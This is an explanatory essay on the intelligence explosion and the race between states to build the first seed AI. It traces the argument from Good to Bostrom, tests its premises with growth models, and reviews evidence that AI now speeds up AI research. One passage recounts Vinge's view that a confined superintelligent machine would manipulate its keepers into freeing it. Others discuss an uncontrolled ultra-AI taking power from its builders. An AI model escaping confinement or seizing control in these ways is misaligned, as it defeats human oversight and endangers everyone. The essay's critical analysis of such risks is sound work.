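# The intelligence explosion and the race to build the first seed AI

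## What is the argument for building the first seed AI before a rival does?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each helps to make a better one, and their abilities far exceed the human level within a short time. The military argument for getting there first is that whoever comes second would lose permanently. If a state built an AI of about human ability, and that AI made itself much cleverer than any person within weeks or months, the state might have weapons and plans that nobody else could match, and could dictate terms to everyone. A government that thinks a rival might do this has a reason to do it first, even if it fears the technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out this argument in order to oppose it. They fear an intense competition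 between the United States and China that at most one side could win and that all humanity could lose.

### The terms

A seed AI is an AI that can improve its own design or build a better successor, leading to much more capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, said he coined the term in a mailing-list message that gave a narrower definition: an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture (Yudkowsky, 1999). Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or learned to build what it lacked using nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). According to *Seed AI*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, the first program may have minimal intelligence and reach the human level only after many rounds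 of improvement. The race argument usually assumes a seed that is already about as capable as a person. It also applies to an AI that designs and trains its successor instead of editing its own code.

Human-level AI does most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some define it more strictly, including Rendall and colleagues, who require it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. An ultra-AI is far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Most recent writers call this "superintelligence" or ASI, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The intelligence explosion is the transition from human-level AI to ultra-AI. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes it as a process in which each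 generation of machines creates more intelligent machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean enough superiority for one actor to impose its will on all others. How much is enough depends on who the others are. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An arms race is a competition in which states build up their strength in response to one another, each afraid of falling behind. With AI, private companies do much of the building. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

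### Where the argument came from

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) set out the central idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He reasoned that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

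Three years later, Good (1962) suggested in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and reaching that of a baby Newton only a little more again. The builders would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed this would happen in 1978. He thought there should sooner or later be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he did not foresee a war if the first two appeared in America and Russia. The machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge. This early version of the two-superpower scenario ends in world government, and Good did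 not discuss what either government might do to prevent the merger.

Good's best-known statement came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

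People who quote the passage tend to drop that condition, as the documentary film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also drop the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." That sentence gives a reason to hurry, but Good wanted the machine to rescue mankind from its other troubles, not to beat a rival. The condition about docility makes the whole benefit depend on control, and Good expected the machine itself to supply the method of control. Barrat adds, citing Good's long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton, that Good later changed his mind about the explosion.

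Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added competition to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation, he wrote, brings such a large economic and military advantage that passing laws against these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

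Vinge also thought that competition would defeat attempts to make the machines safe. He expected a locked-up machine to escape, just as a person confined at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly would surely, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, he argued, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave it clearly less able than versions without them, and people in competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in intelligence but missed its worst consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's argument thus gives reason to expect a race, but also to doubt that winning it would benefit anyone.

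Yudkowsky (2001) added that the first seed AI could gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for making AI benevolent, takes as its default case a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as fast as the physical world allows. Yudkowsky thought an extremely fast ascent was the most likely course and also the prudent one to plan for, much as an engineer plans a bridge for heavier traffic than anyone predicts. In his account the power belongs to the AI, and he was interested in whether a friendly AI would choose to use it. To turn this account into an argument for racing, one has to assume that the AI's power passes to whoever built it, which Yudkowsky did not treat as automatic. In a later message, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go to general intelligence,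 10% to self-improvement and 10% to making it friendly, so he at least counted friendliness among the builders' tasks.

In *Singularity Rising*, the economist James Miller (2012) linked the intelligence explosion to military rivalry between states that have reason to fear both the machine and each other. Another economist, Robin Hanson, reports in *Miller’s Singularity Rising* that Miller described a human-level AI turning itself into an "ultra AI" in weeks, days or even hours, and lists Miller's reasons. Self-reproducing nanotech factories might double in number every hour. On a scale of all possible minds, a chimpanzee is close to the mathematician John von Neumann, so the step from one to the other may be small. And an AI could use materials and structures that evolution could never reach.

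Hanson did not see how any of this would put one AI ahead of the rest of the world combined within weeks. Miller takes that doubt seriously in his book, comparing the lone AI to a James Bond villain whose few henchmen on a private island somehow out-invent every defence contractor on Earth. He concedes that an AI only slightly smarter than von Neumann would have no chance against all mankind. He thinks a sufficiently smart AI would have a chance, but this leaves open how an AI would become that smart while everyone else is also at work.

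In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom analyzed the intelligence explosion by focusing on the leading project. He asked whether the frontrunner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, how large the winning project would be, and whether it would go on to form a "singleton", a single global decision-maker. He also offered a formula for the speed of the explosion, but his main interest was in surviving it. He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate might come to depend on machines in the same way, except that we get to make the first move.

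### The seven premises

Put together from these texts, the race argument has seven premises. "We" stands for whichever state is doing the reasoning.

1. People can build human-level AI.
2. A human-level AI can then improve itself very fast, until it is an ultra-AI.
3. Rivals cannot copy it or catch up in time.
4. Its greater intelligence becomes military power before others can respond.
5. The builder controls the result.
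6. A rival will build it if we do not.
7. Extra effort raises our chance of being first without making matters worse.

Therefore we should race.

If nobody can build human-level AI (premise 1), there is no seed AI to race for, and states can compete only over narrower tools. Vinge took this possibility seriously because, if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of his day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Few people would now base their case on this possibility. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since become much earlier, and a few writers hold that AGI already exists.

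Human-level AI without fast self-improvement (premise 2) would be like a large and tireless staff. That would be worth competing for, but it gives no reason to think that one particular month will decide everything. Fast improvement does not follow from the first premise. J. S. Hall points out that if human intelligence can in time create its equal, that equal could create another of the same level, but it does not logically follow that either can improve without limit. Good's inference has a gap even if every machine does build a better one, because an explosion also requires the gains to stay large and come quickly. If each gain were half the size of the previous one, the machines would keep improving forever, but the total improvement would never reach twice the first gain.

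If rivals can copy the system or catch up (premise 3), the loser is weak for a time rather than permanently subjugated, and coming second is bearable. Whether a rival can catch up depends on how far behind it is compared with the time the leader needs to go from human-level AI to a decisive advantage. A rival six months behind has no time to catch up if the leader needs three weeks, but the same delay matters much less if the leader needs three years. Theft could shorten the delay regardless of how the rival's own research is going, which is why some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect any advantage to be short-lived.

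Suppose next that intelligence turns into military power only slowly (premise 4). The winner then has superb advisers, but its rivals' armies and nuclear weapons still work. New designs have to be procured and produced, and rivals can watch and adapt. Analysts disagree about how much this protects the rivals. Some worry that an ultra-AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent attacker.

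A failure of control (premise 5) damages the argument more than any of these, because it can reverse the conclusion. If the builder cannot direct the ultra-AI, the AI wins instead of the state, and building it first only makes the state lose sooner. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that an AI beyond control might itself be at the top. Miller seems to have reached a similar view. Razib Khan's podcast episode *James Miller* gives Miller's later odds as 90% that AI pushes humans aside and 10% that it leads to the immortality some futurists promise.

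This premise is also in tension with the two about speed and power. The faster an AI improves, the less time its makers have to test it. The more easily it could outwit a rival's general staff, the harder it is to assume that it could not outwit its own side's. An advocate of racing needs a machine that can overwhelm rivals but still obeys its makers. Good made that obedience a condition, but Vinge thought the condition would fail.

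If no rival would build an ultra-AI (premise 6), waiting does little harm and leaves time to work on control. Vinge's argument that somebody always will is strongest when there are many competitors, each able to build one alone. With only two or three capable states, whether a rival will build one depends on what each state is doing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

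The last premise, about extra effort (premise 7), is easy to accept without noticing. Even if being first would be very good for a state, it may gain nothing by hurrying. If the rival matches every increase in effort, both arrive sooner, in the same order, and with less time for precautions. If hurrying means dropping safety rules that slow the work, or frightens the rival into attacking, the state improves its position in the race but makes the race more dangerous.

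### Acting on a small chance, or on a mistake

The argument requires all seven premises to be true. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a chapter sympathetic to the explosion hypothesis, warned that a story made of many probable steps can itself be improbable. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true would be about 21%. At 50% each, it would be below 1%.

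Even a low probability does not defeat the argument, because the stakes are so large. Yudkowsky compared an AI that runs a city's traffic, with a few million lives depending on it, to one that could affect billions of people and the whole future. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second should matter as much as the certainty of the first. He rejected the strict arithmetic but still held that planners should consider the stakes as well as the probability. Defence ministries already think this way about surprise attack. A government therefore need only think the seven premises are possible to take the argument seriously.

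Any estimate of the expected gain from racing should also include the risk of losing control. Let *q* be the chance that premises 1 to 4 are true, so that an ultra-AI would decide who rules. Suppose racing raises our chance of being first and in control by *a*, and that winning this way is worth *V*. Suppose it also raises the chance of losing control by *b*, with a loss of *L*. The expected gain is *q* × *a* × *V*, and the expected loss is roughly *q* × *b* × *L*, since an uncontrolled ultra-AI would be a disaster in much the same circumstances in which an obedient one would be a triumph. Because *q* multiplies both, it doesn't affect which is larger. High stakes multiplied by a small probability can justify taking ultra-AI seriously, but they cannot by themselves favour racing over restraint. That depends on whether *aV* is larger than *bL*, and so on whether we can control the AI and what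 extra effort achieves.

Some drawbacks of racing, such as the expense and the danger of war, do not shrink as *q* falls. The danger of war remains because states act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified fears of an AI-assisted first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Belief in a race can likewise help create one. A government that accepts the argument will spend, hurry and conceal, whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. Its spending and secrecy then give its rival evidence that somebody else will build a seed AI. Even if neither side is confident that an explosion is possible, it is nearly enough for each to think that the other believes it is.

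Policymakers' disbelief could break this cycle. Rendall and colleagues think that, without concrete evidence, policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the reasoning already appears in a military publication. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, calls for the "Free World" to win the AGI race and to avert the existential risks that would remain for the winner.

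## How could a human-level AI improve itself into an ultra-AI?

The race argument works only if the step from human-level AI to ultra-AI is quick. In Good's loop, each machine designs a better one. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends mainly on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than good ideas run out.

### One program or millions of copies

Early writers pictured a single program that edits its own code. Because it would have nothing to build and nobody to wait for, each round of improvement might take seconds. Today's systems fit this picture badly. A large language model's abilities lie in its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during a long and expensive training run. Nobody knows how to improve the weights by reading through them and correcting mistakes. The model can more easily rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives it tools and divides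 up its tasks. But in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expects that a model that keeps redesigning its scaffold, without any change to the model itself, would make some gains and then stall.

Researchers now more often imagine many copies of a model doing a laboratory's research. The copies invent better training methods, write the code and run experiments to test them. The laboratory uses the best methods to train a new model, and copies of that model replace the old ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a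 human researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

This estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. Still, it changes the comparison that troubled Hanson, who could not see how one AI would out-invent the rest of the world. He noted that Miller's book discusses a single ultra-AI and never an economy of many AIs. A laboratory's copies would only have to develop AI faster than a few thousand people do, rather than beat mankind at everything.

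Miller expected the transition to take weeks, days or even hours, for the three reasons already described, but none of them shows how long it would take. Nanotech factories that double every hour would remove the wait for new hardware, but nobody can build one, so the AI would first have to invent them. The small differences between a chimpanzee's brain and von Neumann's suggest that small changes in design can bring large gains in ability. But evolution took millions of years to produce those differences, and an engineer who knew that small changes were enough would still have to find the right ones. The better materials available to an AI are a reason to think that it could go far beyond us, but not that it would do so quickly.

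Bostrom gave a more general account in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. If resistance stays the same while effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If resistance falls, growth is faster, and if it rises steeply, growth slows. The formula helps organise the question, but it is hard to test because nobody can measure resistance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain.

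### The growth model

Economists have a similar model with parts that they can at least try to measure. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for the effort researchers lose to repeating one another's work and to coordination. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much. The exponent β represents what economists call the "fishing-out" of ideas. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and later ones take more labour. Whenever β is above zero, a research staff of fixed size produces ever smaller percentage gains.

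In most industries L is a number of people, which grows slowly. If AI does all the research, L depends on the technology itself. Let A be the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into work, and let C be the computing power that the laboratory gives to research. Then L = C × A, since a model that needs half as much computing power can run as twice as many copies. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

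dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the terms in front of A are constant and can be written as k. With r standing for 1 + λ − β, the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r

The returns parameter r is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which means the growth of the workforce more than makes up for the growing scarcity of ideas. The time A takes to double is proportional to A divided by its speed of growth, or A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1, take the same time if r is 1, and get longer if r is below 1.

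Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings raise A about a thousandfold.

| Returns parameter | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 8 days | 20 months |
| r = 1.5, but no doubling takes less than one month | 1 month | 22 months |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| r = 0.7 | 39 months | 182 months |

The difference between 20 months and 15 years comes entirely from r. At r = 1.5, the equation fits infinitely many further doublings into the three weeks after the tenth, so A reaches infinity before the end of the twenty-first month. The one-month minimum on doubling time prevents this, because A then doubles only once a month from the seventh doubling on. But it delays the thousandfold rise by only two months, a difference that a government watching its rival would hardly notice. Some people find even steady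 growth at r = 1 alarming. A reader who commented on Hanson's review of Miller calculated that an AI doubling its intelligence every six months would be a thousand times more intelligent in five years.

The value of r is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people working on each. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate that the same equation reaches infinity at 19 months. They offer their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

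Chan and colleagues state their results as the ratio λ/β, which they also call r. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when Ord's exponent does, but the two otherwise differ. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with a loop that slows down.

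The value of λ is also odd. In Jones's theory it is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way, whereas 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This may be because computing power was also rising fast in the years behind these estimates. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true value lower. Other omissions would make it higher, such as improvements that laboratories make to a model after its main training run. Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas proved useful.

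### Fast growth without infinity

Hyperbolic growth approaches infinity at a definite date, so its graph has a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. Such curves have misled people before. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is now a few weeks away, and the population is still finite. The curve fitted the past well but could not show when the process behind it would change.

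Ord does not think that anyone in the field literally expects infinite capability, so he asks what would have to happen for growth to be hyperbolic even for a while. He finds that the usual equation makes this look easier than it is, because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every slight gain in A immediately helped to produce the next. Real improvement comes in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train, test and deploy a new model before that model can contribute to research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

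If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by then, however large the gains. An asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on chips that they keep improving, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take four years in total, after which computing speed is infinite.

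The size of each improvement has surprisingly little effect on whether growth has an asymptote. Ord describes a loop in which A grows enormously at every step while the generation time shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of the generation. This loop has no asymptote, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the generations would take infinitely long in total. If the generation time shrinks slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even if each generation adds less than the one before, provided the total gain still grows without limit.

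The usual equation leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as a double exponential. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. This kind of growth is a narrow special case in continuous models, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal kind of faster-than-exponential growth once each improvement takes some minimum time. Li and colleagues reach the same result by another method, finding that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use prevents the asymptote in their models. When they let discoveries arrive at random, a forecaster's uncertainty about the date of the explosion shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, even if the forecaster knows every parameter.

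Generation times differ greatly across AI development. An AI might redesign its scaffold in seconds, but a new method of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements unless the slow ones also advance. In the plausible explosion he describes, growth is exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off near some ceiling.

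This makes Miller's timetable hard to believe for today's kind of AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading training run takes three months or more, so a laboratory can complete at most four full generations a year. An explosion lasting a few weeks would have to happen within a single generation, through quicker methods such as further training of an existing model. But a state could get far ahead without such a sudden explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

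### More researchers or better ones

In Ord's derivation of the model, A is the efficiency of an AI that already does research as well as a person. If A rises a thousandfold, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many of these researchers on the same computers, which adds a great deal of labour but doesn't produce an ultra-AI. Ord says the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that would help more.

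Some research improvements let a laboratory run more copies of an AI, and others let it train a more capable model with the same computing power. Only the second kind would make the workforce cleverer. Chan and colleagues apply their equation to this kind too, but they have to assume that an increase in capability is equivalent to a proportionate increase in the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, because no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. A few improvements in the quality of AI researchers could then achieve what millions of extra copies would not.

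Another danger is that the AI gets better only at the things the loop rewards. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times. It is much harder to check whether a diplomatic plan was wise. Narrow capabilities might therefore accelerate for years while broad ones improved at an ordinary pace. The result would be a superb programmer and mathematician but not an ultra-AI, and a general staff would find it valuable but could not rely on it to run a war. The paper does not rule out a spillover. While working to raise its test scores, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from very few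 examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Loops through chips and the economy

The loop described so far runs through software alone, with a fixed stock of computers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the model to several sectors that help one another. Better AI software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. They call this a technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

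A feedback loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth by itself can do so when combined with other loops. In one version of the condition, from Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, and growth accelerates when the total is more than 1. Suppose the software loop had a strength of 0.8, so that progress would slow down if it were the only loop. If AI companies also spent their rising revenue on more computers, and this added 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

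The best-known number in Davidson and colleagues' paper comes from a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% assumption is modest, but full automation of software research is a strong assumption, because it requires AI that can already do everything software researchers do. The six years do not include the time needed to develop such AI. "Singularity" here means a point at which the equations give infinite growth, so Ord's argument about generation time also applies, since chip factories take years to build however good the designs are.

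The feedback loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slower ones. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop would be enough by itself. The figure is about 65% for the loop through better chip technology and about 80% for the loop through producing more chips. A laboratory can use new software almost at once, while new chips have to wait for manufacturing and construction. A state that hopes to leave its rivals behind in a few months is therefore relying on the loop least likely to keep accelerating. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. That would be very fast by the standards of any other industry, but much slower than the weeks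 or hours Miller describes.

AI could also come to do a large amount of intellectual work without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill (2025) calculates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, mainly because of increasing computing power and better algorithms. If these trends continue until AI does about as much intellectual work as people do, the world's research effort will grow far faster than it does now, even if r is below 1.

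### Will the ideas or the computers run out?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who expect runaway AI improvement assume much more growth than they have justified. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that tasks nobody can speed up will hold back the rest, and that computing will reach physical limits. He adds that in games and scientific prediction, enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady, modest gains in performance.

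There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computer hardware, farming and drug development have needed more and more research labour just to keep progress at the same rate. But the human workforce in those fields grew slowly. Fully automated AI research could expand its own workforce a hundredfold in months or years, an increase that took the United States seven decades with human researchers. This argument meets the objection only if λ is larger than β, and the intervals given above leave that open. It also takes a model that economists have checked against growth of a few percent a year and applies it to growth many times faster. Some problems also have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available.

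To illustrate the objection about slow tasks, suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for the first, the total would fall by only half, and AI could reduce it no further until it found a way to improve the second. Cunningham and colleagues think such bottlenecks will probably produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up in one area and then stalls. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Bottlenecks therefore don't have to stop the loop, but they still could, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest for AI to take over.

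Everyone agrees that intelligence has physical limits, but not on how far above the human level they are. Ord lists several ceilings that AI might reach long before those limits, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and the shortage of training data on things that people know but never write down. The race argument holds only if the lowest of these ceilings is well above the human level. Von Neumann's brain ran on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so it would be surprising if a building full of machines could do no better, but the kinds of machines we know how to build might not be able to.

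Ord also weakens the last objection, about modest gains. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard system for rating players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same record shows exponential improvement if one measures the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. The facts about chess don't determine which scale is right. Anyone who predicts that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent has also chosen a scale. Armed forces would care about what an AI could do to them, which no such number measures.

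Some of the disagreement is over what the singularity hypothesis claims. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson wrote with a co-author in reply to recent philosophical critics, interprets it as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that machines will race to the limits of intelligence, and less frightening to a rival state. Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which contains the model with several sectors and the 60% estimate. These works support one another, but they are not four independent opinions.

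A shortage of computing power for experiments may be the most serious obstacle. AI researchers test ideas by training models with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. More efficient algorithms would not necessarily help. If a test is convincing only when it is at least a hundredth of the size of the largest training run, an algorithm that gets twice as much out of each chip makes the largest runs more ambitious, so the tests have to grow too and the laboratory can run no more of them than before.

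The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for evidence on this in AI companies' spending. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy more computers. The results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read them as showing that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but still possible if they don't. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. AI researchers might get better at this, choose their experiments more carefully, or work out some improvements by reasoning alone. But small tests sometimes give little idea of what will work at full size.

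Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Many of the best recent ideas seem to help only with a great deal of computing power. In an extreme case, an AI workforce would design algorithms that needed more computing power than was available, and AI could then improve itself no faster than companies could build and install chips. But researchers may have looked for ideas suited to large computers because they expected to have larger ones every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found other ideas.

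AI companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company give its research teams different amounts of labour and computing power at random, then compare how much they achieve. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

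## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. They have probably sped up progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An intelligence explosion would also require each speedup to produce a larger one.

### What would count as evidence

The share of the work that AI does is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to speed because of the bottlenecks already described. Even if AI did 80% of the work on a new model instantly, the whole project would go at most five times as fast. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own work, describes one such bottleneck, which is that Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

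Pace is harder to measure, because researchers have to place models from different years on one scale and then work out why the later ones improved faster. AI progress has already sped up once for reasons other than AI's help with research. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed the first of these models when chatbots could do little more than suggest short pieces of code.

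Even if AI speeds up its own development, the effect might happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone could keep it going, without more staff, computing power or other outside help. To show this directly, a laboratory would have to hold those inputs steady and see whether progress still got faster. But each year the leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff, and the world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled.

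### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale that Epoch devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

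Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the rise slightly steeper.

Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records, so it is relying on Claude to judge how much Claude did. No one can convert the 26% into a speed, either. If the work Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real effect could be larger.

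Other figures from Anthropic look more dramatic. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

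There are good reasons to doubt such surveys. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. An influential 2025 trial, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

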